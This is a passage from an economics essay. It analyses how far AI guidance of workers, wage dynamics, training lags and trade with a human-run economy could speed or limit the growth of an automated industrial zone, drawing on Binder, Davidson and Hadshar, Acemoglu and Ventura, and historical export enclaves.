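Such guidance is a large part of the tenfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect before robots take over. Besides instructing individuals, the AI would use the recordings to improve whole factories and to coordinate many people on one project. The estimate multiplies three gains:

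| Gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | In two studies of mostly manual jobs, a worker far above average (about the best in 700) produces 1.6 or 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Firms well above average (about the best in 40) are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers whose jobs AI takes over switch to physical work |

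The product is 12, which they round to about 10, and they stress that the factors are uncertain.

The factor for workers assumes that output per worker follows a bell curve. If a few people are much better than a bell curve would predict, output can improve more, but only if others can copy what makes them better. The factor also assumes that workers set the pace, but a better operator cannot make a furnace melt steel twice as fast.

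*AI's Most Important Number Has Never Been Measured*, a post on LessWrong, argues that AI assistance mainly spreads the best performers' methods, so novices gain a lot, experts gain little or nothing, and the gap between them can close only once. Experienced programmers working on software they knew well became slower with AI assistance. This evidence comes from writing, coding and customer support, so it is only a rough guide to manual work. But Davidson and Hadshar also describe their tenfold rise as a one-time gain, so the post's argument affects the size of that rise more than the reasoning behind it.

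The factor for firms is the largest and probably the most overstated. Well-run firms tend to have better equipment and attract better workers, and AI guidance would not give a poorly run firm new machines. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by using a smaller improvement for firms than for workers. Multiplying the two factors still double-counts some of the advantage if a firm's productivity depends partly on its staff.

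The last factor is not based on a study. If 60 of every 100 workers do physical work, moving the other 40 into it raises the number of physical workers by two-thirds rather than doubling it. Poorer countries have an even smaller share of office workers. Many farm workers there could move to factories, but somebody would first have to supply tractors to replace them. Some office workers would retire or live on savings and benefits instead of taking up manual work.

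The total is about 3.5-fold using the lowest figures in their ranges, 1.6 for workers and 1.7 for firms, and a 30 percent rise in the number of manual workers. That is a little under two doublings, while a tenfold rise is just over three. Davidson and Hadshar are more cautious when estimating how fast robots could multiply, and reject a sixfold speed-up from better workers and firms because new factories take time to build.

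The third factor also overlaps with Binder's 20-fold expansion, which already includes moving the office workers. Only the gains in output per worker can raise that limit.

### What the last jobs pay

Workers in the remaining jobs become more valuable as machines multiply, because each hour of their work lets more machines run. Suppose a $30,000 robot still needs five hours of human work at $35 an hour. If pay rises tenfold, the robot costs only about 5 percent more, so pay could rise a long way before it reduced demand for robots.

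High pay for a task attracts engineers trying to automate it as well as people training to do it, and the engineers may finish first. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would recover its cost in six weeks. At $300 an hour, a $300,000 robot would recover its cost just as quickly.

The prospect of being replaced could discourage people from training. Someone who gives up a $50,000 job for two years of unpaid training loses $100,000. If the new trade pays $75,000, the extra income takes four years to make up the loss, and a person who expects robots to do the work within three years would be wise to refuse. If the trade pays $150,000, it takes one year. Employers can remove the risk by paying trainees, as Wright did during its early three-month courses, though it stopped paying them when it cut the course to four weeks.

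Wages might not rise everywhere. Davidson and Hadshar point out that displaced office workers would add to the supply of manual labour, and that AI guidance could make workers more interchangeable and so even out their pay. A guided novice who can do most of an electrician's work weakens the electrician's bargaining position. Electricians would have reason to oppose the guidance or insist on licences, which would keep qualified workers scarce.

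Very high pay does not guarantee that people will work more hours. People who earn three times as much may decide to work less or retire early, and if everyone in a trade went from 40 hours a week to 30, the trade would need a third more people. A strike by a small group can also be very effective when everything else depends on their work. Some workers may object to an AI watching them through a camera all day, and Davidson and Hadshar concede that higher productivity might mean less freedom.

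Employers sometimes turn willing workers away. American shipyards excluded many people because of their race or sex until the labor shortage and the government's anti-discrimination orders led them to hire more widely. Today, immigration law also keeps willing workers out of jobs. For example, a skilled pipefitter in Manila cannot work on a building site in Ohio without a visa.

### How many doublings can people provide?

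Optimists can point to war industries that doubled their workforce every year by hiring beginners and still raised output per worker. They can also argue that growth would be slower at first. Binder expects the economy's overall production to take several years to double the first time, and electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again. A two-year course fits easily into the first doubling if enough people begin it when robots first become capable.

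The early build-out would most need the scarcest trades. At the fastest growth rate, construction alone could employ nearly five times as many people as it does now before total output had doubled even once. Experienced crews would have to teach and build at the same time, many sites would be far from the available workers, and office workers freed by automation would have no experience in these trades.

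If people still do 5 percent of the work, output can grow at most 20-fold when all the freed workers can move into that work, but only 2.9-fold when a tenth of them can. Guidance that raised output per worker by the lower figures, 1.6 for workers and 1.7 for firms, multiplied together, would raise these limits to about 54-fold (nearly six doublings) and 8-fold (nearly three) (own calculation). If guidance also let more people do the remaining work, the 8-fold limit would rise further.

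Averages make the optimistic case look stronger than it is, however, because one trade with a long apprenticeship can hold back output even when millions of people are available for other jobs. In the wiring example, the economy has 99 potential recruits for every installer but still loses two years because nobody trained them in advance. Several doublings that rely on human labour are plausible if employers can split up the slowest-to-learn jobs, or guide newcomers through them, so that newcomers become useful within months. If those jobs still take years to learn, even the first doubling could be late.

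## An automated industrial zone that trades with the human-run economy

Automated industries could start to multiply before anyone had automated the hardest jobs, because they could buy the products of those jobs. An automated zone of mines, steelworks and machine shops might sell metal, vehicles and machinery, and spend the proceeds on chips, wiring harnesses and repairs from firms that still employ people. "Zone" here means any group of automated industries that buys what it lacks from the human-run economy, even if those industries are in different places.

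### Can part of the economy separate from the rest?

The January 2026 LessWrong post that describes the economy as a graph argues partly from history that the automated part could grow on its own. During the industrial revolution, factories competed with farms for workers until machinery freed farm workers for other jobs. The post expects an automated core of mining and manufacturing to find similar ways around obstacles. Its machines would not need schools or clinics, and it could skip the consumer goods that most factories now make. Its growth would be limited only by raw materials, the speed of its equipment, and the need to buy small amounts of chips or rare earths.

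One reader replied that nearly every industry is within a few steps of steel or copper wire, and added that factories, data centres and airports all need a fairly balanced mix of such staples. A core in the Australian outback would have to make almost all of these staples about as cheaply as the rest of the world does. By the time it was big enough to do so, it would contain most industries. The 1/(1 − *x*) limit on growth from partial automation would then apply within the core.

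However, one industry can depend on another without the reverse being true. A hospital needs steel, but a steelworks without human workers does not need a hospital. The number of industries that depend on steel is therefore a poor guide to how many industries steel depends on. Binder similarly considers AI's ability to replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters irrelevant to the speed of industrial growth.

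The reply is more convincing about how many kinds of goods the core needs. A steelworks uses heat-resistant bricks, lubricants, valves and sensors, and the makers of each need dozens of other products. But a core that makes many kinds of goods can still be small. If it needed 500 kinds of plant, and the smallest efficient plant of each kind cost $200 million on average, the total would be $100 billion, or 0.3 percent of the $34 trillion of capital in Binder's calculation for the United States. Some of these plants would make more than the core could use, but it could sell the surplus.

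The post's author concedes that the 1/(1 − *x*) limit holds at first but expects it to disappear once enough of the core's supply chains close. This depends on AI learning to design and tune production lines reliably. Another reader asks how many materials the smallest closed set of industries would need, and nobody in the discussion has an answer. The size of the core is therefore a guess, but the effect of a given level of purchases is easier to calculate.

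### Imports at a steady price

In the earlier example of a steel economy, every 100 machines build 80 new ones a year and 10 wear out, so the stock grows by 70 percent. If the zone has to sell a share *m* of this output to pay for imports, its growth rate becomes

0.8(1 − *m*) − 0.1

If the zone trades 5 percent of its output for imports, its growth falls to 66 percent a year. At 20 percent, growth is 54 percent a year and the doubling time rises from 12 months to about 15. At 50 percent, growth is 30 percent a year. Growth stops only when the zone trades away seven-eighths of its output.

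A zone can depend heavily on outsiders and still grow quickly if prices stay steady. They are likely to while the zone is a minor customer, as RepRap owners were when they bought screws and chips for their printers.

### When the zone outgrows its partners

A zone that doubles in size has to export and import twice as much. Customers may buy the extra exports only at lower prices, and suppliers may have to use more expensive methods to meet the extra demand. As the zone outgrows its trading partners, its terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to its imports) get worse, and it has to give up more machines for each imported part.

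*The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) shows how falling export prices can slow a whole country's growth. In the model, capital within a country does not have diminishing returns, so an isolated country could grow at its own rate forever. Once countries specialise and trade, a country that accumulates capital faster than average must sell its exports at lower prices. This lowers the return on new capital until the country grows only as fast as the rest of the world. Even a small amount of trade has this effect in the long run. The effect weakens as imports become less important to production, and disappears in a fully closed economy.

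Acemoglu and Ventura estimate the strength of the effect from national data for 1965 to 1985. Each extra percentage point of growth from capital accumulation is associated with a fall of about 0.6 percentage points in the terms of trade. This implies an elasticity of export demand of 2.6, so a 1 percent price cut raises the quantity of exports sold by about 2.6 percent.

The table applies this elasticity to a zone that initially spends 5 percent of its output on imports. Every new machine needs one bundle of imported parts, and the outside economy does not grow. In one case, outsiders supply any number of bundles at a constant price. In the other, the price of a bundle rises by 10 percent whenever the quantity rises by 10 percent (own calculation).

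| Size of the zone | Output sold to pay for imports, constant import price | Growth per year | Output sold, rising import price | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 66% | 5% | 66% |
| 3 times | 9% | 63% | 26% | 49% |
| 10 times | 17% | 56% | 59% | 23% |
| 30 times | 27% | 48% | 79% | 7% |
| 100 times | 41% | 37% | Never reached | – |

Falling export prices alone slow the zone's growth only gradually. If import prices rise as well, the zone takes about five and a half years to grow tenfold instead of three and a half, and it stops growing at 67 times its original size. At that size, it sells seven-eighths of its output to buy parts for replacement machines.

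Even this assumes that a higher price always increases supply. Once suppliers are producing all they can, a higher price only changes who gets the parts. The zone can outbid other customers for a while, but when it is buying nearly the whole supply, the number of parts suppliers can make limits its growth, as in the example with a million parts a year.

In Acemoglu and Ventura's model, a fast-growing country also buys more from others, which raises their returns and encourages them to invest. Suppliers to an automated zone would have the same incentive. But capital is the only input in the basic model, so any country can respond by accumulating more of it. A supplier that depends on scarce technicians, or on a metal that is a by-product of another, can't expand so easily.

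The evidence for the price effect is also indirect. Across countries, Acemoglu and Ventura find no simple relationship between growth and changes in the terms of trade. The effect appears only when they isolate the growth that comes from poorer countries catching up. Growth rates in their data also differed by only a few percentage points. If a zone grew 50 points faster than its partners, the same estimate would imply that its terms of trade worsen by about 30 percent a year, which is far outside the range the data can support.

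*Terms of Trade and North South Relations* (2026) describes a continuing debate over whether the relative prices of primary commodities, such as ores, have fallen. Past industrial growth therefore doesn't show that ores must become more expensive as a zone expands.

A zone could also protect its export prices by selling a wider range of goods. In Acemoglu and Ventura's model, a country that makes more kinds of product can grow without selling more of each one. An automated zone could expand from steel into cars, ships and houses. By Binder's estimate, bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so buyers would not soon run out of uses for these goods.

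### Growth that leaves the zone worse off

Growing output can worsen a country's terms of trade so much that its real income falls. Bhagwati (1958), in *Immiserizing Growth*, worked out when this happens. The danger is greater if the country makes little of what it imports, has difficulty using less of it, and cannot easily switch its own factories to making it. All of these conditions fit a zone that cannot make an essential input.

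They are not enough by themselves. Either foreigners must also respond weakly to better prices, or growth must reduce the country's own production of the goods it imports. A zone might meet the second condition by converting a workshop that made some of its own sensors into one that made more motors.

Suppose the zone sells 100 machines at $30,000 each and spends the $3 million on parts. If the elasticity of foreign demand is only 0.5, the zone must cut the price to $7,500 to sell 200 machines. It then earns $1.5 million, so it gives up twice as many machines for half as many parts. Acemoglu and Ventura rule out this outcome by assuming an elasticity above one.

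A zone under one owner could avoid the loss by selling fewer machines. Competing firms might not, because each would gain by selling one more machine even though their combined sales would lower the price. An export tax or a quota could prevent this. Dinopoulos (2005), in *Immiserizing Growth in Expanding Economies*, reaches a similar conclusion in a model of growth through innovation, where faster growth can lower welfare if markets are distorted, but not if a suitable tax or subsidy corrects the distortion.

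The zone can keep the price of its exports up by selling less, but even on the best terms it can get, those exports will buy only a limited number of parts. If it needs more, it has to sell something else, find another supplier or start making the parts itself.

### Binder's model of the transition

Binder's estimates of how quickly an automated sector would take over a national economy leave out this kind of trade. In the simpler version, investors spend a fixed share of GDP every year on building a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it produces. If *g* is the sector's own growth rate, *s* is the share of GDP invested from outside, and *k* is the capital needed per unit of yearly output, total output doubles after

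ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)/*g* years

If investors put in 13 percent of GDP, about what the United States now spends on buildings, equipment and other physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. With 0.1 percent, it takes about twelve. If *g* is 0.6 and *k* is 3, the formula gives 4.5 and 12.5 years (own calculation). Investing 130 times less delays the doubling of total output by only about as long as the automated sector takes to double seven times, because compounding soon contributes far more than the outside money.

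The more detailed version follows 71 US industries. An imaginary planner decides which industries to expand while keeping people's consumption at today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because the economy makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Among the industries that matter most for growth, energy takes longest to double because it is already large and new power plants need a lot of capital. Because every industry needs energy, Binder thinks energy output is probably the best single measure of the economy's size.

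If plants run as they do now, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in less than two more years. Emergency operation shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays lengthen it to about four. If people save 30 percent of output and new capital takes a year to enter service, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Scrapping houses and offices for their materials would save at most a few months, partly because people are using most of them.

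All of these figures are based on the assumption that the automated sector is self-sufficient. In the simpler version, outsiders supply money and goods to start the sector, but its own growth never depends on imports. In the detailed version, net exports stay at their current level, and American industry provides everything needed for expansion. In his August essay, Binder explicitly assumes that the sector needs neither human labour nor inputs from the non-automated economy.

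Suppose instead that the automated sector must import goods worth 5 percent of its output from human-run industries that make up 1 percent of GDP. When the sector's output reaches a fifth of today's GDP, those suppliers must have doubled in size to serve it without taking parts away from their existing customers. When its output equals today's GDP, they must be six times their original size. At 60 percent growth, the sector would get from the first point to the second in 2.7 years, so its suppliers would have to grow by about 40 percent a year (own calculation).

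Investors who put in 13 percent of GDP could pay for all of these imports at today's prices until total output had doubled, so money would not be the main obstacle. But the suppliers would also have to compete with the zone for investment. *parrotrobot's Shortform*, an online forum thread, discusses an example in which an automated sector can absorb unlimited capital at high returns, so capital leaves the businesses that employ people and wages fall to zero.

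That result would not hold for workers whose product the automated sector needed. As their product became scarce, its price would rise until their firms were worth investing in again. But other human-run businesses might shrink, including some that these suppliers depended on. The transition could therefore begin much as Binder calculates and then slow several years later, when the suppliers could no longer keep up.

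### Who controls the missing input?

A sole supplier can charge far more than its costs, but only up to a limit. In the steel economy, engineers could build a machine that worked 60 percent as fast without the missing part, which would allow the zone to grow 38 percent a year. The zone would grow at the same rate if it gave up 40 percent of its output for the part, so it would refuse any higher price. For a $30,000 machine, this limit is $20,000 for a part that might cost $10 to make (own calculation).

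A patient supplier might charge much less. If it took 5 percent of the zone's output instead of 40, the zone would grow by 66 percent a year instead of 38. The supplier would earn less at first but more per year after about seven and a half years, provided it could expand production to match. The lower price would also give the zone less reason to look for a substitute. Competition between suppliers would push the price down further.

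Governments can use a supplier's position for purposes other than profit. China restricted magnet exports through licences, and ASML's monopoly similarly lets the Dutch government restrict exports of lithography machines. Export controls can also cover software. Binder notes that the US government temporarily placed them on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model a few days after its release. A zone that relied on a foreign AI model to direct its robots could lose access to new versions, even if it made every physical part itself.

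A cut-off gives a government leverage until the zone can replace the input. If the zone takes three years to build its own plant and makes do with the slower machines until then, it ends up 38 percent as large as it would have been at 70 percent growth. That could matter a great deal to rival states. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

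Countries that host automated industry usually have less leverage than countries that control a unique input. Binder expects that if one US state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighbouring state. If only one country supplied a metal, moving the factories would not help. But a supplier country that stopped trading would lose the zone's cheap goods, and the zone might retaliate. Acemoglu and Ventura note that specialised countries have market power that tempts them to tax trade, although all would do better if they agreed not to. *Immiserizing Growth As Seen By Bhagwati, Samuelson, And Others* (2007) describes a case from the economist Paul Samuelson in which a trading partner's policy leaves a growing industrial country worse off.

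Workers have leverage too, especially if they provide services that the zone cannot stockpile. In the example parrotrobot discusses, workers would be far better off if they kept their own capital and cut themselves off from the automated sector, which would lose little because it doesn't need them. But if the sector relied on them for wiring or repairs, their departure could stop its growth, so threatening to leave would give them bargaining power.

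Workers and suppliers have this power only until the zone can make the missing input itself. After that, refusing to sell it has no effect. Those who expect the zone to replace them therefore have a reason to bargain early, perhaps for a permanent share in its ownership instead of a high price for a few years.

Trade also depends on the zone's owners respecting other people's property. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, a commenter compares the situation to building factories on an alien planet, where the builders could buy resources from the natives but could also trick them, push them out or kill them. Binder warns that an automated economy could outproduce any rival in weapons. An owner with that advantage might take a mine by force, but taking a chip plant would be less useful if its engineers left or refused to work.

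### What happened in real enclaves

Some existing industrial enclaves have bought very little from the economies around them. Mexico's maquiladoras, which have operated since the 1960s, are factories that import parts duty-free and assemble them for export, mostly to the United States. Even after more than thirty years, Mexican suppliers provided only a few percent of the factories' materials. Foreign parts were cheap and reliable, and head offices abroad often chose the suppliers, so the factories had little reason to switch to local ones.

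By contrast, Korean firms supplied about 3 percent of the materials used in South Korea's Masan export zone when it opened at the start of the 1970s, but more than 40 percent within roughly a decade. The government let local suppliers import their own materials duty-free, and the zone's administrators gave them technical help. Korea was also expanding its steel, chemical and electronics industries at the time, so capable suppliers were becoming easier to find.

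Offshore oil projects also often import most of their specialised equipment. Norway used its control over oil licences in the 1970s to favour competitive Norwegian suppliers and to get foreign companies to share technology. Its shipyards and engineering firms learned to build platforms and subsea equipment, and later exported them. They already had long experience building ships, which many oil-producing countries lack.

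China's export factories offer a larger example. The economists Hiau Looi Kee and Heiwai Tang estimate that the domestic share of the value of Chinese exports rose from 65 percent in 2000 to 70 percent in 2007, as factories replaced imported materials with Chinese ones. The imported share fell from 35 to 30 percent, or by about 2 percent a year, while the imported share of materials in Masan fell by roughly 5 percent a year (own calculations).

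If a zone reduced its imports per machine at these rates, its long-run growth could exceed the growth of its import supply by only 2 to 5 percentage points a year, far too little to sustain annual doubling. An automated zone might do better, since AI could speed up the engineering and expensive imports would create a strong incentive to use fewer of them. The enclaves had no comparable incentive because none was large enough to use up the world's supply of the parts it needed.

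In Masan, the new suppliers were also firms outside the zone, so Korea became more self-sufficient while the zone still bought most of what it used. This suggests that the human-run economy around an automated zone might fill some gaps in supply before the zone could. But it would have to start early, as Korea did while imports were still plentiful, because a fast-growing zone's orders could multiply while new suppliers were still building their plants.
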